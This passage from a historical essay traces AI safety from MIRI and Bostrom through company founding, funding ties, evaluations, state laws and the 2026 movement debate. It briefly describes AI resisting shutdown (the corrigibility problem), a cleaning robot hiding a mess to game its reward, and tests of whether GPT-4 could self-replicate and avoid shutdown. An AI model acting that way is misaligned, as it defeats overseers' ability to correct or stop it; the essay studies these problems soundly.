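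The request also required most people to give up very little. Adamala made a real sacrifice by abandoning a goal she had a grant to pursue, though a mirror cell was still far off. The group's recommendations did not restrict ordinary synthetic cells, which were Glass's specialty. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no research group was known to be working on a mirror organism, but nobody could have finished one anyway, so this is weak evidence of self-restraint. Zhu is among those who object to a stricter rule, which would affect his work. He may be right, but his objection suggests that agreement will be harder to reach once people have to give up more.

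In November 2026, Glickstein still put mirror life 10 to 30 years away. Smith has heard estimates that $500 million to $1 billion would be enough to build it, possibly much sooner. He thinks the usual forecasts leave out the help advanced AI could give, although much of the remaining work is laboratory trial and error. The geneticist George Church, one of the 38 authors, thinks it could happen within a few years.

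Smith doesn't expect a norm to be enough. He cites human embryo editing, where scientists could go up to the forbidden step and one of them took it. He therefore wants rules on the technologies that lead up to mirror life, and wants governments to use the kinds of capabilities that keep nuclear weapons from terrorists. The challenge might also come from a respectable business. Glass imagines a drug company promising that its mirror organisms are completely safe because it can contain them, though he told Zadeh that "perfect biocontainment is a myth."

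## AI safety before wide attention, 2000 to 2022

The biologists who feared mirror life persuaded the people who had wanted to build it to stop. In AI, by contrast, several founders of the leading companies shared the fear that people might lose control of the technology, but they built it anyway. Critics have argued ever since that the early warnings helped create the danger.

### From mailing lists to company laboratories

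Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Singularity Institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. The founders wanted to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky later decided this assumption was completely wrong. According to *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, by about 2003 the institute had turned to what researchers now call *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. From roughly 2006 it concentrated on building communities, including LessWrong, a discussion website Yudkowsky started in 2009.

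Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the subject to a far larger audience in 2014. Bostrom argued that a machine much cleverer than people could have almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off. The book became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking gave similar warnings that year. Newspapers covered the warnings, but elected politicians did very little.

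In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young non-profit, held a conference in Puerto Rico for leading AI researchers and people who feared that AI could cause a catastrophe. An open letter called for research on making AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for it. The next year *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* restated some older worries as engineering problems. For example, a cleaning robot might knock over a vase because its objective didn't account for the vase, or hide a mess if its reward depended on not seeing one. One of the paper's six authors, John Schulman, had already co-founded OpenAI. By 2017 both OpenAI and DeepMind had safety teams. Two other authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, after Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI.

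The field was still tiny. A 2016 MIRI fundraiser raised $589,248 from 251 donors, according to *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*. By 2020 the institute expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million a year, according to its *2020 Updates and Strategy*. 80,000 Hours put worldwide spending on catastrophic risks from AI at about $50 million in 2020. In 2022 it estimated that about 400 people worked directly on the problem, with a plausible range of 200 to 1,000. Anthropic's first funding round, in 2021, raised $124 million, about two and a half times the estimated worldwide spending for 2020.

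### Concepts that lasted and research that didn't

MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares (2018), argued in *2018 Update* that the early years had made people less confused. In 1998, he recalled, even people who later became serious thinkers on the subject would say that anyone could simply unplug a dangerous AI. By 2018, he wrote, a 14-year-old could skip that stage by reading Bostrom.

The unplugging question is an example of what the early theorists worked out. Suppose a program expects to achieve a value *N* if its operators leave it running and *S* if they switch it off. If *N* is larger, the program has a reason to keep them away from the switch. If *S* is larger, it has a reason to get itself switched off, perhaps by frightening them. If the designers make the two equal, the program has no reason to prefer either outcome, but it also has no reason to repair a broken switch or to put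 a working one in any new program it builds. Researchers at MIRI and Oxford analysed this problem, which they called *corrigibility*, in a 2015 paper. They didn't find a solution that met all their requirements, but they replaced a vague reassurance with a problem that others could work on.

Soares thought that concern spread among machine learning researchers only after its advocates had clarified their own thinking. That is plausible, but the technology was also improving quickly. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, recalls in *Diary of a Doomer* that he knew the arguments about AI takeover as a student and thought they were pretty good. He wasn't alarmed, because he expected human-level AI to take at least a century. In 2012 he watched Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures and saw that neural networks worked. He cut his estimate to a couple of decades and changed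 career as a result.

Much of the early technical research had little use. Soares conceded in 2018 that machine learning researchers weren't using MIRI's theories, but said they weren't meant to. In 2017 MIRI had begun a more practical programme, which it hoped would find an alternative to gradient descent, the standard method of training a neural network by adjusting its numbers in small steps to reduce its errors. Soares thought systems made by gradient descent would be too opaque to align. In December 2020 he announced that the programme had "largely failed", and he didn't know whether to blame the theory, the difficulty of the subject or MIRI's own execution. Companies went on to build large language models with gradient descent. Toby Ord's argument about nearsightedness fits this case well.

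Researchers inside the companies had more practical success. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Paul Christiano, published a way to train AI from human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips and chose the better one, and a second model learned to predict their choices. The AI was then trained to score well on those predictions. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which nobody knew how to specify in code. OpenAI later used the method to turn its language models into helpful assistants, including ChatGPT.

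The method made AI systems more obedient and much easier to sell. *What just happened?*, a participant's later history of the field, contends that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic twisted the idea of alignment research towards making AI more capable. The backflip experiment shows why alignment and capability are hard to separate, since a system that does what people want is also a better product. Some models of early research may therefore be wrong to assume that early safety work only made the world safer.

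### Norms, and whom they bound

The community and the companies near it wrote several norms before AI had wide attention. None had a monitor or a penalty from outside.

| Norm | Whom it bound | What had become of it |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017 | Signatories, by their own word | Still public in 2022, while the signatories' companies competed |
| OpenAI's charter, April 2018 | OpenAI, which interpreted it | Still in force in 2022, with its main promise never invoked |
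| MIRI's nondisclosure policy, November 2018 | MIRI's staff | Still in force in December 2020, when the main research it covered had failed |
| Staged release of GPT-2, February 2019 | OpenAI | Over by November 2019 |

In 2017, participants at a Future of Life Institute meeting at Asilomar adopted 23 principles, each supported by at least 90% of them. One was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety in a race. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, both signed. The principles are evidence that people from rival companies agreed about the danger of racing, but they didn't define cutting corners or oblige any company to slow down. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 had specified precautions for particular types of experiments, so colleagues could tell whether someone had broken the rules.

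OpenAI's charter promised a more specific sacrifice. If another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would decide whether the rival was close enough and whether its values were good enough. Anthropic's founders claimed to care about safety when they started the company in 2021, and OpenAI competed with it. That didn't break the promise, because Anthropic wasn't obviously within two years of success, but it shows how easily the promise could go unused.

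In November 2015 Sam Altman told Musk that OpenAI's planned bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of anything that might compromise humanity's safety, according to emails that OpenAI later published. Altman, Musk and Sutskever would hold three of the five board seats. A month earlier Altman had suggested that he and Musk be the first members of a separate "Safety Board", The Verge reports. Under either plan, the people who ran or paid for the project would have had a large part in judging whether it was safe.

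MIRI went further than any company by keeping most of its results secret unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares explained that he couldn't tell whether MIRI's discoveries would turn out to be more like interval arithmetic or probability theory. Inventing interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, wouldn't help anyone build a faster computer, but probability theory eventually led to programs that recognise images, which nobody could have predicted from the early theorems. He also reported that researchers had been avoiding ideas that might help AI developers, and that they thought more freely in closed meetings.

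Soares expected the secrecy policy to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from outsiders. In the fundraiser that began that month, 345 donors gave $946,981 (MIRI, 2018). This was short of the $1.2 million target, but it suggests that many supporters accepted the secrecy. The policy did more harm when the research failed, because outsiders couldn't learn much from the failure or check whether MIRI had given up too soon. The policy probably kept some ideas from spreading, but those ideas hadn't worked, so developers were unlikely to have gained much from them. Still, MIRI showed real restraint in giving up academic credit and useful feedback.

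In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a model that could write fairly convincing paragraphs, because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news. It published only a version about a twelfth of the size. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two recent graduates of Brown University announced that they had replicated the full model with about $50,000 of computing. OpenAI released the full model in November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

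The nine months gave OpenAI time to look for misuse, but the graduates showed that one company's caution could delay a model of this kind only briefly. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers and charged for access, which let it watch for misuse and cut off users. Withholding a model was much easier when it was also a way to make money, so the later policy is weaker evidence of self-restraint than the first.

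Some expectations were never written down. By one account, an important early backer believed Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier of AI, while several employees later said it had only been a priority at the time. Friends may see no need to record such things, but without a record nobody can tell whether a promise was broken.

### Housemates, funders and board members

The community's members were well placed to know what the companies were doing. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a three-year, $30 million grant to OpenAI (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board, help oversee safety and governance, and visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy expected to benefit more from this partnership than from the research the grant funded. In an interview quoted in *What did AI Safety's specific funding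 of AGI R&D labs*, Karnofsky later said that the board seat was a way to help OpenAI's governance "at a crucial early time".

The grant announcement also listed Karnofsky's personal connections. Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. She later joined OpenAI and then co-founded Anthropic. These ties gave Karnofsky better information than most outside funders would have had, but a harsh judgement of OpenAI could have hurt his friends and future relatives. To its credit, Open Philanthropy disclosed the conflict, but in August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures.

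It is hard to find a decision that Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board changed. One commenter who had checked the correspondence and spoken to Karnofsky wrote in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?* that Karnofsky made room for safety concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. The commenter added that a board member's influence is difficult to prove. This is fair, since a good member may prevent a bad decision before anybody hears of it. Open Philanthropy had planned an in-depth review after three years but does not appear to have published one. During Karnofsky's time on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit company and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft, and it isn't clear whether he objected.

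Insiders also noticed problems that the public didn't hear about for years. In 2017 OpenAI co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't "been able to fully trust" his judgements, according to court documents in *OpenAI Email Archives*. The documents emerged from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change of structure, which a jury rejected in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). Brockman and Sutskever's message was as frank as Robert Pollack's 1971 call to Paul Berg, which led Berg to postpone an experiment, but Altman still became chief executive in 2019.

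Leaving was the most forceful thing an unhappy employee could do. Amodei and his colleagues had deep inside knowledge of how OpenAI handled safety when they left, and they used their expertise to start a competitor. Their departure may have put some pressure on OpenAI, but it also added another company to the race.

People who stayed friendly with the companies had reasons to keep quiet. In *What just happened?*, the writer admits to having once voted down an early critical post for fear that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. Open Philanthropy also funded both a leading developer and one of its most pessimistic critics, MIRI. It gave $4.38 million of the roughly $6.4 million in donations that MIRI listed for 2020. Wei Dai, who had argued that AI safety was urgent, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly to avoid becoming biased in its favour. Others invested and donated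 much of the proceeds to safety work, which paid for more research but gave them a stake in the company's success.

### Mockery, polite indifference and a narrow circle

Krueger joined Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal in 2013. He hoped to learn that experts had good reasons not to worry about extinction, but found that most hadn't thought about it. Over drinks, a labmate asked what would happen after superhuman AI. Krueger answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone looked at him as if he were crazy.

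By one account, virtually all AI researchers were annoyed after *Superintelligence* came out by what they regarded as ignorant speculation. Bengio played down the danger on Canadian radio and sent the recording to the group. Krueger replied that the alarmists were mostly right, and the argument ran to 66 emails, including 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. In person, Bengio pointed out that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent. Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, compared worrying about superintelligent machines to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Krueger later told Canadian MPs that extinction was a taboo subject and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it.

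Krueger is a committed campaigner looking back on an argument he thinks he won, so his account needs some caution. He sounded slightly more optimistic in his emails at the time, telling colleagues that research on very advanced AI was quickly becoming "a reputable scientific field". His supervisor also answered him at length, which suggests the subject wasn't entirely taboo. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%. Nearly half wanted society to give research on AI risks a higher priority. Many researchers apparently took the danger more seriously in a private survey than Krueger's colleagues did when talking over drinks.

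The early community made its academic problems worse. Yudkowsky had no degree, and much of the discussion took place on blogs, where few AI researchers would look. Soares complained that he knew of no AI journal or conference that would publish a paper whose main result was that its authors were less confused. Better manners and more journal articles would probably have helped, but wouldn't have persuaded everybody. Even Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook and had been speaking publicly about the risk since 2013, was dismissed by some deep learning researchers because he came from an older tradition. Deep learning had only recently begun to succeed, and its pioneers were reluctant to hear that this success might be dangerous.

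Other critics, AI ethics researchers who studied discrimination, surveillance and the power of technology companies, thought the AI safety community worried about the wrong harms. In a 2016 *New York Times* article, "Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem", Kate Crawford argued that talk of superintelligence distracted from systems that already treated people unfairly. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that commercial programs for identifying gender from photographs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women, but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

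Many safety researchers replied that extinction would be far worse than any of this and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. Both sides had a point, and neither needed to dismiss the other's work as a waste of time. The same company might fail to test a product for both bias and dangerous behaviour, for the same commercial reasons. In December 2020 Gebru lost her job at Google after a dispute over a paper criticising ever-larger language models. Safety researchers who hoped to influence companies from inside had good reason to study her case. But the two groups mostly went to different meetings, relied on different funders and read different authors.

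Obscurity may have worsened the rift, because safety researchers could get funding and jobs within their own circle without persuading anyone in the other camp. But the groups also disagreed about how likely catastrophe was, and more contact between them would not have resolved that.

Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies* goes further and argues that the circle was small by design. According to the article, the field spent years talking to researchers, executives and a few policymakers because it feared that public attention would start a race. It also reports that women were rare, particularly in technical jobs, and that people already harmed by AI had little say. In a survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts about two years earlier, the main complaints were that the field was too theoretical and too insular.

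The fear of starting a race was reasonable, as Transformer acknowledges. But the field never consistently kept quiet. *Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and Soares complained in 2018 that most work motivated by AI safety was outreach. That outreach went mainly to people with technical skill, influence or money. It reached some of the people most able to build advanced AI before others who might have wanted a say in whether to build it.

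The field's money came from an equally small circle. Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, had bought about $500 million of Anthropic's shares, and its charitable fund had become a major source of grants. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, some safety groups lost money they had expected. Many of the field's donors and researchers, including Bankman-Fried, belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The scandal therefore damaged the reputation of people who had nothing to do with the exchange, just before ChatGPT brought the field a much larger audience.

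### Did the warnings create the companies?

Daniel Filan, one of the 17 experts, said that if the three biggest oil companies had all been founded by people worried about climate change, "you might think that something was going wrong." Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who run LessWrong, similarly criticized their own community, which they thought had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and had probably brought advanced AI closer, though they were quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted them in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), agreed that the influence was remarkable but viewed it more favorably.

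DeepMind's founders already wanted to build human-level AI, but the AI safety community helped them meet an investor. In 2010 Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg met Peter Thiel through the Singularity Institute's annual conference. According to a *Book review* of a history of the company, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because so few other people would, and he declined to invest more in late 2012 because it had become too expensive and mainstream.

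Warnings influenced OpenAI more directly. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Altman praised it on his blog in February 2015. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* shows that Altman wrote to Musk that May that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought "almost definitely not" and concluded that somebody other than Google should develop it first. Musk particularly feared Hassabis. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk's complaint about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Brockman and Sutskever said OpenAI's purpose was to make the future good and avoid an "AGI [artificial general intelligence] dictatorship".

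These emails are good evidence because the founders wrote them at the time and didn't expect the public to read them. But the founders feared, at least partly, that a rival would control AI, whereas Yudkowsky and Bostrom mainly feared an AI that nobody could control. Someone worried only about a rival could reasonably try to build AI first, but anyone worried about an uncontrollable AI would find it harder to see how another competitor helped.

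In February 2023 Altman credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and with being "critical in the decision to start openai". Yudkowsky was by then one of OpenAI's fiercest critics, so Altman may have enjoyed exaggerating, but his account is consistent with the emails.

The usual reply is that others would have built the technology anyway. In 2013, Google hired Hinton and Facebook hired the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun. In 2017, Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. None of these developments depended on Bostrom. Some of Anthropic's early backers similarly argue that its founders could easily have raised money from ordinary investors.

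The commenter who defended Open Philanthropy's grant put the probability that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%". This must be right in the narrow sense, since OpenAI had already existed for more than a year. Another commenter answered that money could still have affected whether OpenAI succeeded, and gave an example in which each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a model that impresses investors. OpenAI says it received about $130 million in total donations as a non-profit. With all of that money, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%. Without the $30 million grant, it would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

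Under those invented odds, the grant mattered but was not decisive. It would have mattered much less if OpenAI could have drawn on the $1 billion its founders originally pledged. The first commenter also objected that investors often fund companies that show smaller signs of progress, so OpenAI might have survived without a spectacular result.

There is stronger evidence that OpenAI made AI arrive sooner. Around 2019, according to the same *Book review*, DeepMind underestimated how much models would improve as developers made them larger, and fell behind for a while. OpenAI, where Amodei was a leading advocate of larger models, bet heavily on them with GPT-2 and GPT-3. If its best-funded rival hadn't yet recognized the benefits of larger models, OpenAI probably did make powerful language models arrive sooner. Nobody can say whether the difference was months or several years, because Google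 had the computers and staff to change course quickly.

Altman thought that somebody would inevitably build AI, so he helped to start OpenAI to try. This prediction also became more accurate as people acted on it. By 2021, the researchers leaving OpenAI could make it with more confidence, because OpenAI was now one of the companies they expected to build AI.

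## AI safety after wide attention, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within a year heads of government were making policy about the dangers of AI. Two open letters came first. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory stopped. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered a new AI company about two weeks before the letter appeared. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed it. Yoshua Bengio, who had played down the danger to his own research group less than a decade earlier, also signed.

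On 30 October 2023, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to tell the government about their safety tests. Two days later, Britain opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States also set up institutes to test advanced AI. AI safety now had both steady news coverage and political action, so it was no longer obscure by the end of 2023.

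Voters were slower to take an interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that web searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after both letters and the summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers ran stories linking chatbots to suicide. Candidates began to campaign on the subject only in 2026. According to Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026), Democrats and their allies ran two advertisements mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024, but messages about AI or the power of technology companies appeared in 136 federal and gubernatorial races in 2026. Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies, and its figures compare advertisements with races, but the change is too large to be explained by the way they were counted.

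### What the early researchers supplied

Some of the tools that companies and governments adopted in 2023 came directly from the older AI safety community. Paul Christiano, who had helped invent training from human preferences, left OpenAI and founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. Beth Barnes, another former OpenAI researcher, led its evaluation team. Before GPT-4's release, the team tested whether the model could copy itself to other computers, gather resources and avoid being shut down. In its account of the test, OpenAI explained why this mattered using an argument that Nick Bostrom had popularised in 2014, that power is useful for almost any goal.

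GPT-4 failed at these tasks, but that was only mildly reassuring because the evaluators couldn't retrain the model to be better at them and never had the final version. The method clearly came from the early field, since the same people brought it from there into the companies.

Barnes's team became an independent organisation, METR, in December 2023. Three months earlier, Anthropic had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes dangerous capabilities a model might develop and the precautions the company must take before going further. Anthropic credited Barnes's team with originating the approach. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months, and in May 2024 sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to do the same. Each company still decided for itself whether its model had reached a threshold, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's 2018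 charter.

The early field also supplied staff to the government institutes. Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in April 2024. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI and DeepMind, became research director of the British one, and David Krueger helped plan its research. Governments could have hired other people, but in 2023 few specialists outside the safety community had thought much about testing whether a model could escape control. In 2025 the British institute did look elsewhere, taking an interim director from GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*.

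### From a vetoed bill to three state laws

The early AI safety field helped promote the first major state bill on the subject, California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety was a registered co-sponsor, a role open in California to outside groups that propose or promote a bill. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, commission yearly audits and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

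Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and Wiener used much of it in a milder bill, SB 53, which became law a year after the veto. Anthropic endorsed the bill, saying it would formalise what Anthropic and other leading companies were already doing. The law's main requirement, a published safety framework, therefore originated with Barnes's team and reached the law through the companies' voluntary policies.

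New York's RAISE Act has a less direct link. Assembly Member Alex Bores, who wrote it, originally wanted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In December 2025 Transformer reported that Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into a version of SB 53, and she largely succeeded. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. The table's summary of what the laws require draws on The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

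| Law | Main duties of large developers | In force | Evidence of a link with early safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 | Anthropic said the law formalised existing company practice |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | The governor reworked the bill on the model of SB 53 |
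| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to the other two, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Start of 2027 | Resemblance only: SB 1047 would also have required audits |

Illinois legislators may have taken the idea of audits from SB 1047, but they could just as easily have borrowed it from accounting.

The provisions that survived were mostly ones companies had already accepted. Bores's ban on releasing dangerous models and Wiener's shutdown requirement both disappeared. Early safety work gave legislators something specific to write into law, but the companies' willingness to comply seems to have determined which parts became law.

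### Informal access becomes formal

Holden Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board depended on a grant and personal trust. When he left in 2021, Helen Toner, who had once worked for him at Open Philanthropy, joined the board. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving almost no details. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. The directors' access had given them the power to remove him, but they couldn't persuade most employees that they had good reasons.

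METR's arrangement with Anthropic is more formal. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that six METR staff had access to the company much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but can't veto the reports.

Three weeks later METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR also said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. Earlier insiders had kept this sort of disagreement to private messages. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, saying it could help other developers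 speed up, so outsiders cannot check part of the conclusion.

The comparison with banks also flatters the arrangement. A bank can't turn its examiners away, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

### Attacks on money and motives

As soon as politicians began listening to AI safety researchers, reporters asked who was funding the field. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) described fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies whose salaries were paid by Open Philanthropy through a non-profit called the Horizon Institute. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The article suggested that the fellows were steering Congress towards remote catastrophes and away from present harms. Two months later, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies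 were also financing AI fellows in Congress, so effective altruists were not the only ones doing this. But because AI safety researchers had spent years talking mainly to each other, they had few allies to point this out.

Individuals became targets too. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported that some staff at the US standards agency had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment because they feared his connection with effective altruism would damage the agency's objectivity, but he still got the job.

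The suspicion continued after the change of government in 2025. Anton Leicht, an AI policy writer, says in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that senior officials in the Trump administration monitor AI safety funding and readily dismiss advice they can trace to the field's major donors. He doesn't name the officials. If he is right, this is a clear case of a credibility deficit, because the officials are judging advice by who paid for it.

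Another accusation is that talk of catastrophe encourages regulation that protects the leading companies, since they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun said this in October 2023. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said it about Anthropic two years later. The accusation had some merit in 2023, when Altman asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful models. It fits the state laws less well, because their main duties fall on the largest developers. New York's apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

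Campaign donations also complicate the accusation that leading AI companies want regulation in order to keep rivals out. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) traces $25 million given to Leading the Future, the main industry campaign network, to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. The network argues that regulation entrenches incumbents, so Brockman is funding opposition to rules that, by its argument, would protect OpenAI, one of the largest incumbents. Anthropic, however, gave $40 million to Public First Action, which supports regulation. Anthropic does want regulation, as the accusation claims, but nobody has shown that its motive is to keep rivals out.

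Distrust came from the left as well as the right. In an April 2026 Transformer article, a former Biden official said that Silicon Valley sees effective altruists as politically close to Elizabeth Warren, the left-wing senator, while people on the left in Washington "think EAs are the devil." Warren has since used Anthropic's safety warnings against the company. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes her complaint that Anthropic warns of existential risk while planning the largest stock market flotation in history.

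### What 17 experts thought had gone wrong

Many insiders shared some of these criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each about the field's mistakes. Nine thought it had relied too much on long, abstract arguments, particularly those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Eight thought it was too insular, and six criticised how it communicated. Five said it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and four thought too many people deferred to a handful of leaders. These counts are minimums, because the interviewer didn't put every criticism to every person.

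Most of the complaints about insularity in the interviews were that the field ignored other experts. Two respondents wanted better relations with AI ethics researchers. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for the social sciences, or less jargon. Only three said the field had underestimated what the public and governments could do, though Transformer cites the interviews in support of reaching a broader public.

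The experts also disagreed with one another. Four thought some advocates sounded too extreme, whereas Krueger thought the field was too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Three opposed campaigning for a pause in AI development and one supported it. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, defended the early theoretical work, arguing that nobody then had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on, but he thought the best work was now all empirical. His argument is a fair defence of the researchers, though it also supports Toby Ord's point that some research is better left until later.

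Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, explained why outsiders were suspicious. The field was raising large sums, seeking influence in companies and governments, favouring people who shared its concerns when hiring and awarding grants, and keeping some of its research secret. Members could justify each of these, but people who simply wanted power would behave in much the same way, and outsiders could not easily tell the difference. Ngo thought the field should be more open and explain the risks in terms the public could check.

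The interviewer warned readers not to give the results much weight. Everyone interviewed already believed to some extent that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and nobody from MIRI was available, although several respondents criticised it.

### The argument over a mass movement

By 2026 many people in the field wanted a popular movement. Transformer's April article argues that AI safety advocates, by staying behind closed doors, left a vacuum that industry lobbyists, populist politicians and a few violent individuals have filled. That month somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk from AI and reportedly posted in an online forum run by the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article suggests that an organised movement would have given such anger a better outlet, and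 notes that decades of climate activism haven't led to similar violence against oil executives.

A protest against the AI race in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most. Alex McCoy, of the campaign group Humans First, told Transformer that larger crowds would turn out over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He said Congress was going to legislate anyway and would respond to whichever groups had organised.

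Some experimental evidence supports his choice of subjects. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to relate to a danger unlike anything they have experienced. But the researchers were already trying to build public pressure for AI regulation, and what people say after reading a message doesn't reliably predict whether they will march or vote.

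Leicht had argued the opposite in September 2025. He thought AI safety had two assets, expert credibility and spontaneous public support for regulation, and that a manufactured movement would endanger both. Earlier that year the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. Leicht believed this was partly because senators thought the opposition to the ban was genuine. If donors had paid to organise it, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as artificial.

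He also doubted that a movement could stay useful. Experts keep changing their minds about which policies would reduce the risk, and people who have rallied around one demand tend to see a change as betrayal. By 2025 companies had moved far beyond GPT-4, so a movement built around halting AI at that level would have been left with an unworkable demand. Road safety campaigners can switch from seat belts to speed limits because everyone can see whether deaths are falling, but no comparable figure exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Leicht expected campaigners against big technology companies to take the movement over. He preferred small groups with a specific constituency, such as young people or artists.

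Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises a similar doubt, since striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence have little in common.

Both arguments look partly right in light of the 2026 elections. The backlash against data centres spread without the AI safety field creating it, as Leicht's view of organic support would suggest. But its organisers set its demands, as McCoy had warned would happen if the field stayed away. A limit on new data centres might slow AI development or just move construction elsewhere, but it wouldn't require anyone to test a model.

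### The fear of raising the alarm too soon

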